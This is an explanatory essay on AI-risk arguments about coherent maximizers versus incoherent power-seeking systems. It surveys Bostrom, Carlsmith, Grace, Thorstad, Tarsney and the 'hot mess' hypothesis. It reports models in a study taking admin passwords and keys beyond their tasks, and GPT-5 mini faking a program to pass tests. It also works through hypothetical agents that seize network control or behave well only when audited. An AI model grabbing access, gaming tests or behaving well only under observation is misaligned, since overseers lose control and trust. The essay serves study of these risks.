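# Are incoherent AI systems with power-seeking tendencies less dangerous than coherent maximizers?

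## What do "coherent maximizer" and "power-seeking tendency" mean?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend. Much of the field's concern with catastrophe centres on misalignment risk, the risk that a very capable system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, and does so well enough to overpower anyone who tries to stop it. In the classic version, the system has one fixed goal and seizes power because power helps it reach that goal. Today's AI systems mostly look different. They are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can act on computers when given the tools, and they misbehave inconsistently. The same model may follow its instructions in one attempt at a task and take an administrator's password in the next. Researchers disagree about whether this inconsistency makes such systems less dangerous than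 a single-minded one, partly because they use some words in different senses.

### Goals, utility and maximizing

A goal is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about and that helps explain why it takes those actions. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, makes this idea exact with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the chooser prefers. Because nobody can be sure beforehand which outcome an action will bring, the theory also uses probabilities. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

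The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker values staying dry with an umbrella at 5, staying dry without one at 10, and getting wet at 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees the first outcome, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 8 and 2, their ranking would be the same, but leaving the umbrella behind would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

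A coherent maximizer has one fixed goal and always takes the option it expects to serve that goal best. The goal can be good or bad, and the system may or may not be clever. A maximizer with false beliefs about the world would make choices that serve its goal badly.

No physical system fits the definition exactly, because the calculation is intractable. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, therefore places real systems on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along, and a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees is much further along. Grace thinks humans may be not very far along the spectrum but still close enough to maximizers to be alarming.

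Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe require much less than a coherent maximizer. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, bases his argument on "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Such a planner need not maximize expected utility, keep the same objectives in all circumstances, or plan all the time, so a proof that AI systems will never be coherent maximizers would not refute his argument.

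### Power, and a tendency to seek it

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, computing capacity, passwords and influence over people all qualify, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also counts information and better thinking. This breadth matters for instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

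A power-seeking tendency is a disposition to gain or keep access, resources or influence beyond what the task needs. A system may show it only in some situations and without any further goal, so the term assumes less than "coherent maximizer" does. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) used a similar definition to test seven language models by putting them in charge of a simulated Linux computer. The test took the minimum access each task required as the baseline and looked for anything beyond it. For example, a model asked to make the remote-login service accept only cryptographic keys has to change the service's settings, but if it also adds its own key to the administrator's account, it gains lasting access that nobody asked it to have. An automated judge flagged power-seeking in just under 2 percent of 2,800 tasks. After a check against human reviewers, the estimates for individual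 models ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent. Such figures describe propensity (what a system is inclined to do in a certain setting) rather than capability (what it is able to do).

Studies define power-seeking differently. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which examines simulated communities of AI agents, limits the term to actions that accumulate control or surplus resources, such as attacking others while already secure. It classifies attacking to get the minimum needed to survive as self-preservation. Azarm and colleagues count self-preservation as one of five kinds of power-seeking, so the two studies' rates of power-seeking are not directly comparable.

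None of these definitions requires a system to want power the way a politician might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The agents scored points only for hiding or finding, yet the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers.

Scheming is a narrower idea that means behaving well while observed in order to pursue a different goal later. Azarm and colleagues distinguish it from power-seeking, since a model may exceed its permissions while treating this as the best way to do its task. They also separately score specification gaming, more commonly called reward hacking, which means earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. In one of their runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini failed to build a database program from its source code, then wrote a fake program that returned the outputs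 the tests checked for. Goal misspecification means that the makers train a system towards a target that differs from what they wanted, for example by rewarding a helpdesk program for closing complaints when they cared about solving them.

### Agents M and T

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the contrast. Both manage a company's servers and have passwords only for the machines they need.

Agent M's only goal is to keep the number of open repair requests as low as possible, and it takes extra access whenever that serves the goal. If an administrator's password would let M close requests faster, M takes it. But if M expects an audit to uncover the theft and lead to M's removal, after which requests would pile up, it leaves the password alone. M's conduct can therefore change from day to day while its goal stays the same.

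Agent T does the same work without such a goal. A run is one attempt by one copy of a model at one task. In 98 of 100 similar runs, T finishes with the access it already has. In the other 2, it takes the administrator's password, once to get past an error message and once because it misreads an old note as permission. It doesn't use the password for anything else in either run. T has a power-seeking tendency but is far from being a maximizer, and its rate of 2 in 100 falls within the range that Azarm and colleagues estimated for real models.

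### Four meanings of "coherence"

Writers on AI risk use "coherent" for at least four properties, and a system can have one of them and lack another. So it is less obvious than most people would think that M is more coherent than T.

An agent's preferences are consistent if its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, without cycles that someone could exploit. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. That person will pay a little each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, ending with the original apple and less money. Very odd behaviour can still be consistent in this sense. For any history of behaviour, one can write down a utility function that rates that exact history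 above every other, so even a robot that only twitches on the floor can count as consistent.

Behaviour is single-goal when it is well described as serving one fixed goal. A shopper who trades off a hundred different goods at steady rates has consistent preferences, but nobody would describe the shopping as the pursuit of one goal. A thermostat's behaviour is single-goal, because everything it does serves to keep the room at the set temperature.

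The thermostat lacks long-task persistence, the ability to keep working effectively towards one end over many steps. It only compares the present temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off, so it could never carry out a job in which the fortieth step depends on the third. Agent M might lack persistence too. M is defined by what it aims at, so a version that lost track of its plans after ten steps would still be aiming for fewer open requests.

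A system can be persistent without having a single goal. A government can run a railway or a pension scheme for decades while one ministry pays farmers to grow tobacco and another pays for campaigns against smoking. Such conflicts make a government less effective. AI Impacts compares them to two people who want to go to different places and keep changing who drives, so they cover little distance in either direction.

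The remaining sense concerns only whether a system makes the same mistakes each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from an Anthropic research programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers over many runs, and variance is the error that comes from answers differing between runs. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when a model always makes the same error, to 1, when the errors have no systematic part. A model that picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question every time scores 0, and the score rises as its answers vary more.

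Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how often the model errs. Agent T seldom errs but scores very high. If a run counts as 0 when T keeps to its permissions and 1 when T exceeds them, variance makes up 98 percent of its squared error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the web forum LessWrong, points out that a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, a co-author of the Hot Mess paper conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another commenter had asked how anyone could think AI agents were becoming less coherent when the whole industry was trying to keep them coherent over longer tasks. That objection concerns persistence on long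 tasks, which the paper did not set out to measure, and a model can become more persistent while also becoming less coherent in the paper's sense.

### Three parts of "dangerous"

"Less dangerous", like "coherent", can mean several things: that a system is less likely to cause harm, that the harm it could cause is less severe, or that people are more likely to notice the harm and correct it in time. M and T may compare differently on each. Over an ordinary month, T could well be more likely than M to cause harm, because M holds back whenever it expects trouble. But given enough ability, M could cause much more severe harm because, unlike T, it has a use for any additional access.

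Carlsmith gives most weight to whether humans can correct a failure. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup, whereas a capable agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to "notice, contain, and correct" the failures of systems that do not seek power before those failures reached an existential scale. T fits neither of his cases well, because it sometimes gains power it should not have but does nothing to defend it. An engineer who reads the logs will find the password and can take it back, but T may already have used it to delete the only copy of a database.

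### The question and the main positions

The dispute is over whether systems like T, as they become more capable and more numerous, are less dangerous than systems like M, and in which of these respects. The hot mess view is named after a hypothesis that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the Anthropic study, proposed in 2023 and supported with a small survey. He suggested that more intelligent systems behave less like optimizers of a single goal. Hägele and colleagues write that, on this view, future failures will sometimes be "industrial accidents", and the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They do not regard the accidents as harmless, and they want relatively more research on reward hacking and goal misspecification.

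*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* takes the opposing side, arguing that a high share of variance among a model's errors is no reason to expect a far more capable system to avoid pursuing goals contrary to human interests. Other critics accept that advanced systems may be incoherent but don't find this reassuring. One commenter on the same post notes that Google is both less coherent and more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees. Another suggests that a sufficiently intelligent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent but less intelligent one.

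People also disagree about whether systems like T will stay as they are. Grace doubts that economic incentives generally favour the far end of her spectrum, because a customer who cannot state a goal exactly has reason to avoid a machine that pursues it without limit. AI Impacts, in a page written mainly by Grace, also finds some pressure on any system with preferences to become more coherent, but does not settle how strong that pressure is.

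## Why are coherent maximizers thought to be so dangerous?

The classic argument for AI catastrophe applies even to systems with harmless goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that such systems will behave harmfully unless their makers design them carefully. The argument has several steps, and only some of them require the system to be a coherent maximizer.

### From a harmless goal to a conflict with people

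In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so by its own standard being off is a terrible outcome and it will try to prevent it. It also has reason to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and take their resources. Nobody programmed the robot to value survival or computing time. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in almost every sufficiently powerful system "unless explicitly counteracted".

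*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost every final goal is compatible with almost every degree of intelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher, defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals real systems will have.

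Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things help with a wide range of final goals. He lists five: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. The second is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose engineers want to rewrite the pi machine so that it forecasts the weather. The rewritten machine would approve of the change, but the current machine judges it by its present goal, and the change would mean fewer decimals of pi. The current machine therefore has a reason to stop the engineers.

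A coherent maximizer is thought to have reason to act against people because they can switch it off or rewrite it, and because they use matter and energy that it could use. This is so even if their goals aren't opposed to its own. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if energy were short they would still compete for it. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligent system that cared only about one small region of space could have reason to gather resources far outside it, to build defences and to calculate better ways of using the region. He also warns against taking comfort from good behaviour. A machine built to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most decimals, and destroy them as soon as it expected that to produce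 more.

Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently or that competes with others of similar power.

Carlsmith's version of the argument also covers the people who build and deploy the systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) powerful AI systems that plan and act will become possible and affordable; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that instrumental convergence supports the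 third premise, because power would serve most useful goals, and the fourth, because it gives misaligned systems a reason to seek power.

### Where the argument needs coherence

The argument depends on coherence at the step from "power would help" to "the system will seek power whenever it helps". Orthogonality and the claim that power is useful don't depend on coherence. For example, an administrator's password gives access to the same machines whether a maximizer or an incoherent system holds it.

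Grace argues that utility maximization is what makes a large class of goals deadly, because a maximizer has reason to control anything that gives it any influence over the outcome it wants. She doesn't think this is true of every system inclined towards an outcome, because a system can tend to produce an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She calls such systems "pseudo-agents", and every real goal-directed system is one to some degree.

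Her clearest example is a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably, but it would never look for a strange new way to get a tidy house. She also imagines systems that try to make Walmart profitable. They forecast demand and plan strategy, but they don't invent technology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because they only behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable.

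The relevant kind of coherence is pursuing a single goal and maximizing it. Consistent preferences aren't enough, since a robot that only twitches on the floor can have them and still have no use for a second computer. Omohundro tries to link consistency to maximizing by arguing that capable systems will turn themselves into maximizers because inconsistent preferences waste resources, though whether they must do so is disputed.

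### A gamble with a 1 percent chance

A small calculation shows what maximizing adds. Suppose Agent M, the maximizer that manages a company's servers, now has the slightly different goal of closing as many repair requests as it can, with each one worth 1. If M keeps to its permissions, it will certainly close 100 requests. If it instead tries to seize control of a much larger network, it has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, in which case it will close 1,000,000 requests. If the attempt fails, the company shuts M down and it closes none.

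The gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, which is 100 times the value of the safe option, so M takes it even though it has a 99 percent chance of failing. If the company improved its security and cut the chance of success to 0.1 percent, the gamble would still be worth 1,000, and M would still take it. M would choose the safe option only if the chance of success fell below 1 in 10,000.

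Agent T makes no such trade-off. If the prize for seizing the network were a thousand times larger, T would still take the administrator's password in only 2 runs out of 100. T might also take a useless password, which M would leave alone if taking it carried any risk.

M's choice depends heavily on the shape of its goal. In each row of the table below, M has a different goal but faces the same two options and takes the one with the higher expected value. Where delay matters, M would close the 100 requests today and the 1,000,000 in 30 days.

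| What M values | Sure 100 | Gamble | M's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request closed, whenever that happens | 100 | 10,000 | Gamble |
| Up to 100 requests, and nothing beyond that | 100 | 1 | Safe option |
| Every request, worth 10 percent less for each day of delay | 100 | about 424 | Gamble |
| Every request, worth 20 percent less for each day of delay | 100 | about 12 | Safe option |
| The square root of the number closed (some aversion to risk) | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
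| The base-10 logarithm of the number closed plus one (strong aversion to risk) | about 2 | about 0.06 | Safe option |

M is a coherent maximizer in every row, so coherence alone doesn't produce the dangerous choice. A maximizer with a bounded, short-term or strongly risk-averse goal can prefer to stay within its permissions.

None of these features is a guarantee, though. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count again and again, and if getting those resources has no downside, it never has a reason to stop. Similarly, suppose M wants only to close 100 requests and has a 99.9 percent chance of doing so with its current access. If more access would raise the chance to 99.99 percent with no downside, M takes it. If taking it brings a 1 percent risk of being shut down, M's chance of finishing falls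 to about 99 percent, so M doesn't take it. A bounded goal therefore protects people much better against power grabs that are risky for the agent than against ones that aren't.

Short-term goals work in a similar way. Grace gives the example of a player who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, and so shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. But the goal has to be short-term relative to how quickly gaining power would help achieve it. In the table, M still gambles when value falls by 10 percent per day, which is very steep by human standards.

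Risk aversion can even push M towards power when its current position is unsafe, because a cautious agent then has reason to look for a safer one. Suppose there is an even chance that the company will replace M before it closes any requests. The version of M that values the square root now expects 5 from staying put and 10 from the gamble, so it gambles.

How much this matters depends on which goals AI systems will have. Grace notes that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years ahead, so the economic incentive to train AI systems to have very long-term goals may be limited. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limits in space or time ("maximize pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight"). Both are predictions about what developers will find worth building,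 and neither source gives data to support them.

### Is power useful for almost any goal?

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* formalizes the convergence thesis. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption, and that its goal is unknown. He represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He measures power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

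Some of his results favour the classic argument. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the random agent is more likely to choose the wider position. If the wider position extends the narrower one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. M's gamble is an extreme case of this.

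But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one does better in the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So neither position is simply more powerful. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

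This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will. Such power would serve almost any goal, so most maximizers would give up a lot to get it, unless their prospects were already very good. In a crowded world where nobody can get close to it, and where pursuing power rules out attractive things like a quiet private life, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

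Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who suggested a different topping. Each therefore has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses anything by it. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the case the classic argument is about.

He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems' goals will resemble random ones. He answers the complaint that his model gives no exact probabilities by arguing, fairly, that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

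### Would an AI system go that far?

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they are likely to pursue it, and that many would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he objects that its defenders mostly establish the first. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

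Thorstad's objection differs from Grace's, and he deliberately sets aside whether AI systems will be maximizers. A coherent maximizer could also have the scruples he describes if its utility function penalizes harm to others, but the penalty must be large enough to deter it. Suppose M's utility function subtracts 5,000 for trying to seize the network. The gamble is then worth 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000, and M still takes it. With a penalty of 20,000, M refuses, but if the prize grows from 1,000,000 requests to 10,000,000, the gamble is worth 80,000 even after the penalty, and M takes it. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping": the system values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He doubts that anyone has shown that developers will build such systems.

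Much of Thorstad's case concerns training. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run its drug trials sooner. Thorstad thinks this is plausible only for a system too crude to understand the order. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do such a thing, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can give the right answer to a hypothetical question, and the models that Azarm and colleagues tested sometimes exceeded their permissions on real tasks. Still, those models took passwords and keys, and Thorstad's point is that no known failure of training comes close to the scale required by the argument he is criticizing.

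Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Roughly, a choice that keeps more options open than another is the better one under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Being shut down leaves a machine with no options, so avoiding it is better under most assignments. Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most machines would go there and stay. Either this is true, and engineers have an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless, or counting options is a poor way to predict what a machine will do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer. He adds that training gives a system its values for reasons, just as his own upbringing did, so the number of possible bad values is weak evidence of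 how likely the system was to end up with one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend a version of the classic argument, though they call it credible rather than established. By AGI they mean AI that is superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They consider the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than moderate power does. They answer that a sufficiently superior system would gain a great deal by disempowering humanity and give up little, and that extreme power serves open-ended goals better. They add that a system with more direct ways to reach its goal may still seek power as well, just as people need water above all but still look after their health in other ways.

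They also respond to the objection that AGI will be a bundle of competing habits instead of a maximizer. They expect any AGI to be able to plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems, and a system that plans can see that power would help. Even a system that doesn't plan could have dangerous habits, since training keeps the habits that earn rewards, and gaining power often helps earn rewards. As a possible human parallel, they suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

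Thorstad, by contrast, believes that most people find world domination unappealing. Neither paper offers evidence on the point. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a good case that an incoherent system could still seek power, but noticing the value of power doesn't settle how far a system would go to get it. They concede that systems that are not coherent maximizers, or whose goals are closed-ended, may be less drawn to extreme forms of power-seeking, though nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments.

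### What disappears without coherence

A system that is more like T than M poses less of the danger that comes from weighing every option against one goal. M is most likely to misbehave where it would gain the most, whereas T lapses wherever it meets an error message or an ambiguous note. Unlike T, M has a reason to stop people from changing its goal. M may also keep to its permissions only because it expects an audit, in which case a thousand runs without a violation are little evidence of what it will do when it doesn't expect one. T's past runs are better evidence of its future behaviour, provided that the later runs resemble the earlier ones. An overseer can use these differences only if they can tell which kind of system they have.

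The change is also gradual. A system that correctly judged its opportunities and took them nine times out of ten would be almost as dangerous as one that always did.

Other dangers don't depend on coherence. A system that can plan for the length of one job can work out that a password would help it finish, and take the password, even if it has no goal beyond that job. People could also misuse AI systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an obedient AGI could let a small group dominate everyone else. The AGI would not need a goal of its own, but it would have to be reliable enough to carry out the group's plans.

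The harm a plan does also depends on how far the system gets with it, and a system can get far without a lifelong goal. Russell's cancer-curing machine needs only a few weeks to give everyone tumours. If it dropped the project the next day, it wouldn't be a coherent maximizer, but people would still have the tumours.

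## What is the "hot mess" view, and what evidence did it begin with?

The argument that a system will seek power whenever power would help assumes that the system pursues its goal consistently as well as cleverly. In a March 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, treated this assumption as something to test. He suspected that it was wrong, and that smarter systems would tend to be messier, pursuing their goals less consistently.

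### Superintelligence without "supercoherence"

He used "superintelligence" to mean intelligence far above that of any human or human institution, and "supercoherence" to mean the matching extreme of coherence. He plotted the two on separate axes of a chart and put a thermostat in the corner for things that are supercoherent but unintelligent. The paperclip story, in which a machine overthrows governments to make more paperclips, requires a system that is both superintelligent and supercoherent. He thought people who tell the story usually argue for the superintelligence and take the supercoherence for granted.

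He gave three reasons for doubt. First, humans seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, but their goals are inconsistent and change over time, and they often sabotage themselves. He saw no clear sign that smarter people do this less. Second, in his experience, when the language models of early 2023 misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived that a small change in the prompt, or in the random numbers used to generate the answer, would have altered. They almost never misbehaved because they had a clear rival goal. Third, pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very demanding constraint, and he expected it to become harder to meet as a system grows more complex.

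Sohl-Dickstein argued in a footnote that training an AI system towards a definite objective need not make it coherent, because people use trained models in situations the objective never covered. Language models, for example, first learn to predict the next word of a text, which has little in common with most of the jobs people give them. He added that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, often has no fixed objective, because the system learns partly from out-of-date data and several models change at once.

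His "hot mess theory of intelligence" is the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. "Hot mess" is slang for someone or something in spectacular disorder. If he is right, misaligned systems will more often pursue no consistent goal than relentlessly pursue the wrong one. He compared the risks from the first kind of system to industrial accidents and misinformation, and attributed existential risk only to the second kind.

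He concluded that people should worry less about extinction from errors in value alignment. He still supported alignment work. He also thought several other AI catastrophes were at least as plausible, including a world war in which every side uses AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at civilians.

Some readers rejected his account of the field. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter denied that most work on AI risk assumes AI will be more coherent than humans, and was planning for systems about as incoherent as humans, at least at first. Carlsmith's version of the argument for AI risk supports that objection, because it requires planning but not maximizing. The hot mess essay addresses the paperclip-maximizer version.

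### Fourteen volunteers and sixty entities

No accepted measure of intelligence or coherence works for ants, companies and computer programs alike, so Sohl-Dickstein used people's judgements instead. He recruited 14 volunteers he knew personally. All had or were working towards a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both.

Four volunteers each wrote one list:

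- well-known machine learning models of varied capability
- non-human organisms
- well-known people of varied intelligence
- human institutions, such as companies, governments and non-profits

Together the lists contained 60 entities. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked all 60 by coherence. One person both listed the organisms and ranked intelligence, so 14 people filled 15 roles. (Hägele and colleagues, who describe the survey again in their 2026 study, count 15 subjects.)

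Sohl-Dickstein asked the raters to judge intelligence by capability and to ignore, as far as they could, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. He worded the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous. The raters were asked how well the entity's behaviour could "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He told them to judge machine learning models by their behaviour in use, not during training.

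He took sensible precautions against biasing the result. The volunteers didn't know his hypothesis, he didn't choose the entities, each rater saw them in a different random order, and nobody ranked them on both qualities. He called the exercise a pilot and its results "suggestive rather than definitive".

He then averaged the ranks. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, the entities that one group of raters ranked higher for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence by the other group. When he plotted all 60 together, coherence still fell with intelligence within each category, but the categories differed in overall coherence. At the same rated intelligence, machine learning models were rated far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain the gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only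 if it helps its members survive and reproduce.

Organizations received high ratings for intelligence and were more coherent than he would have expected from individuals. He suggested that internal rules might let an institution direct many people towards one end more steadily than any of them could manage alone. But he warned against reading much into comparisons between categories. At least one rater had rated every organization as more intelligent than every individual human because organizations are made of humans.

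The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across categories, but their coherence rankings often differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein thought the downward trend held despite this, because the error bars on the averages were smaller than the effect. These error bars show roughly how much an average might change with a different handful of similar raters. They can't show whether the six people were answering the same question, and he suspected they weren't.

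### What were the raters ranking?

The three wordings have different meanings. Someone who divides their time sensibly between a job, a family and a garden isn't optimizing one thing, but isn't undermining themselves either. A compulsive gambler may care about little except the next bet and ruin himself over it. A rater who relied on the first wording might rank the gambler as more coherent than the person with the balanced life, while one who relied on the third would do the opposite. The first wording is also ambiguous, because a utility function need not describe a single goal. A rater with mathematical training may have allowed for that, while another may have pictured a single obsession.

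Sohl-Dickstein sensibly proposed varying the definition to see whether the trend changes. Nobody had done this when Hägele and colleagues reused the data three years later. They reversed the coherence ranks and labelled the result "error-incoherence". But no rater had looked at repeated attempts at the same task, so the rankings are at best indirect evidence about variance.

A second difficulty is that simple things may seem coherent because they are easy to describe. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty oak won't pull the lever, but a rat might well learn to, so the rat is the better example of something pursuing a goal. Yet a short description covers nearly everything an oak does, and raters may have counted that as coherence. Another commenter made the same point with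 a ball rolling downhill, which one can describe perfectly as minimizing its potential energy.

More capable things also have more ways to look incoherent. A person who leaves a window open on a cold day while the heating is on seems to be sabotaging themselves. A thermostat wastes the same heat when someone leaves a window open, but we don't call it incoherent, because it can't close windows. The person has more options, and so more chances to fall short of what they could have done.

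Sohl-Dickstein raised a version of this problem himself, writing that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and that people may just understand fewer of a crow's reasons. If so, the survey measured how well raters could follow an entity's behaviour, and they would have rated a superintelligent system with a perfectly consistent plan among the least coherent.

The safest description of the result is therefore that people rate smarter things as less coherent. Anthropic similarly described it as a finding about subjective judgement when it introduced the 2026 study.

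### Who got onto the lists, and how far the trend reaches

The way the lists were selected could have produced part of the trend. A commenter suggested that organizations become notable by being intelligent, coherent or both, so any list of notable organizations will show a trade-off between the two. Suppose that of 100 organizations, 25 are both, 25 are only intelligent, 25 are only coherent and 25 are neither. If the last group never becomes well known, half of the 50 intelligent organizations on the list are coherent, compared with all of the other 25. Intelligence then seems to go with incoherence, although the two are unrelated among the full 100.

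The commenter didn't think this explained the ranking of animals and plants, which seems right, since coherence isn't why people have heard of oak trees. It could matter for the models and the people, because the instructions for those two lists asked for well-known examples. The instruction for institutions asked only for diverse ones, but anyone writing such a list from memory will mostly name institutions they have heard of.

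The list of humans also ran only from about median intelligence upwards, because the volunteer who wrote it was uncomfortable naming people whom others regard as unusually stupid. One LessWrong reader who checked the raw data noticed that Sohl-Dickstein had published no separate plot for humans, and thought that the humans alone gave his hypothesis little support. The reader also found that only two of the five intelligence raters had placed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, above an oak tree. Ranking the two against each other probably doesn't mean much, since it is less likely that three people trained in neuroscience or machine learning thought an oak tree at least as intelligent as GPT-3. This problem does less damage to the trend within each category, where the raters were comparing, for example, models with models.

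Nothing on the lists was superintelligent, so the survey supports a claim about superintelligence only if the trend continues far beyond the range it covered. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that it might not. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent entities could examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, and that perhaps humans already do this when they found organizations with a mission. He also allowed that a system could become more effective while becoming less coherent, if its raw capability grew fast enough. A reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that AI is developed very differently from how humans and animals came about, so a trend among animals may not carry over.

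Some of Sohl-Dickstein's critics were in a weak position too. The reader who checked the raw data expected coherence to appear only well above average human intelligence, and admitted that this meant no experiment possible at the time could settle the matter. Sohl-Dickstein had complained about this problem. In computational neuroscience, where he did his PhD, clever theories had contradicted one another for years because nobody had data good enough to refute any of them, and he thought AI risk was in a similar state. His survey was poor evidence, but it quantified an assumption that others had only argued about in prose.

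### Would messy failures be visible early?

Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherent misalignment would be easier for the people overseeing AI to notice. A supercoherent system with a slightly wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with human interests, and then act against people without warning. If models are merely incoherent, he wrote, "this will be obvious at every stage of development".

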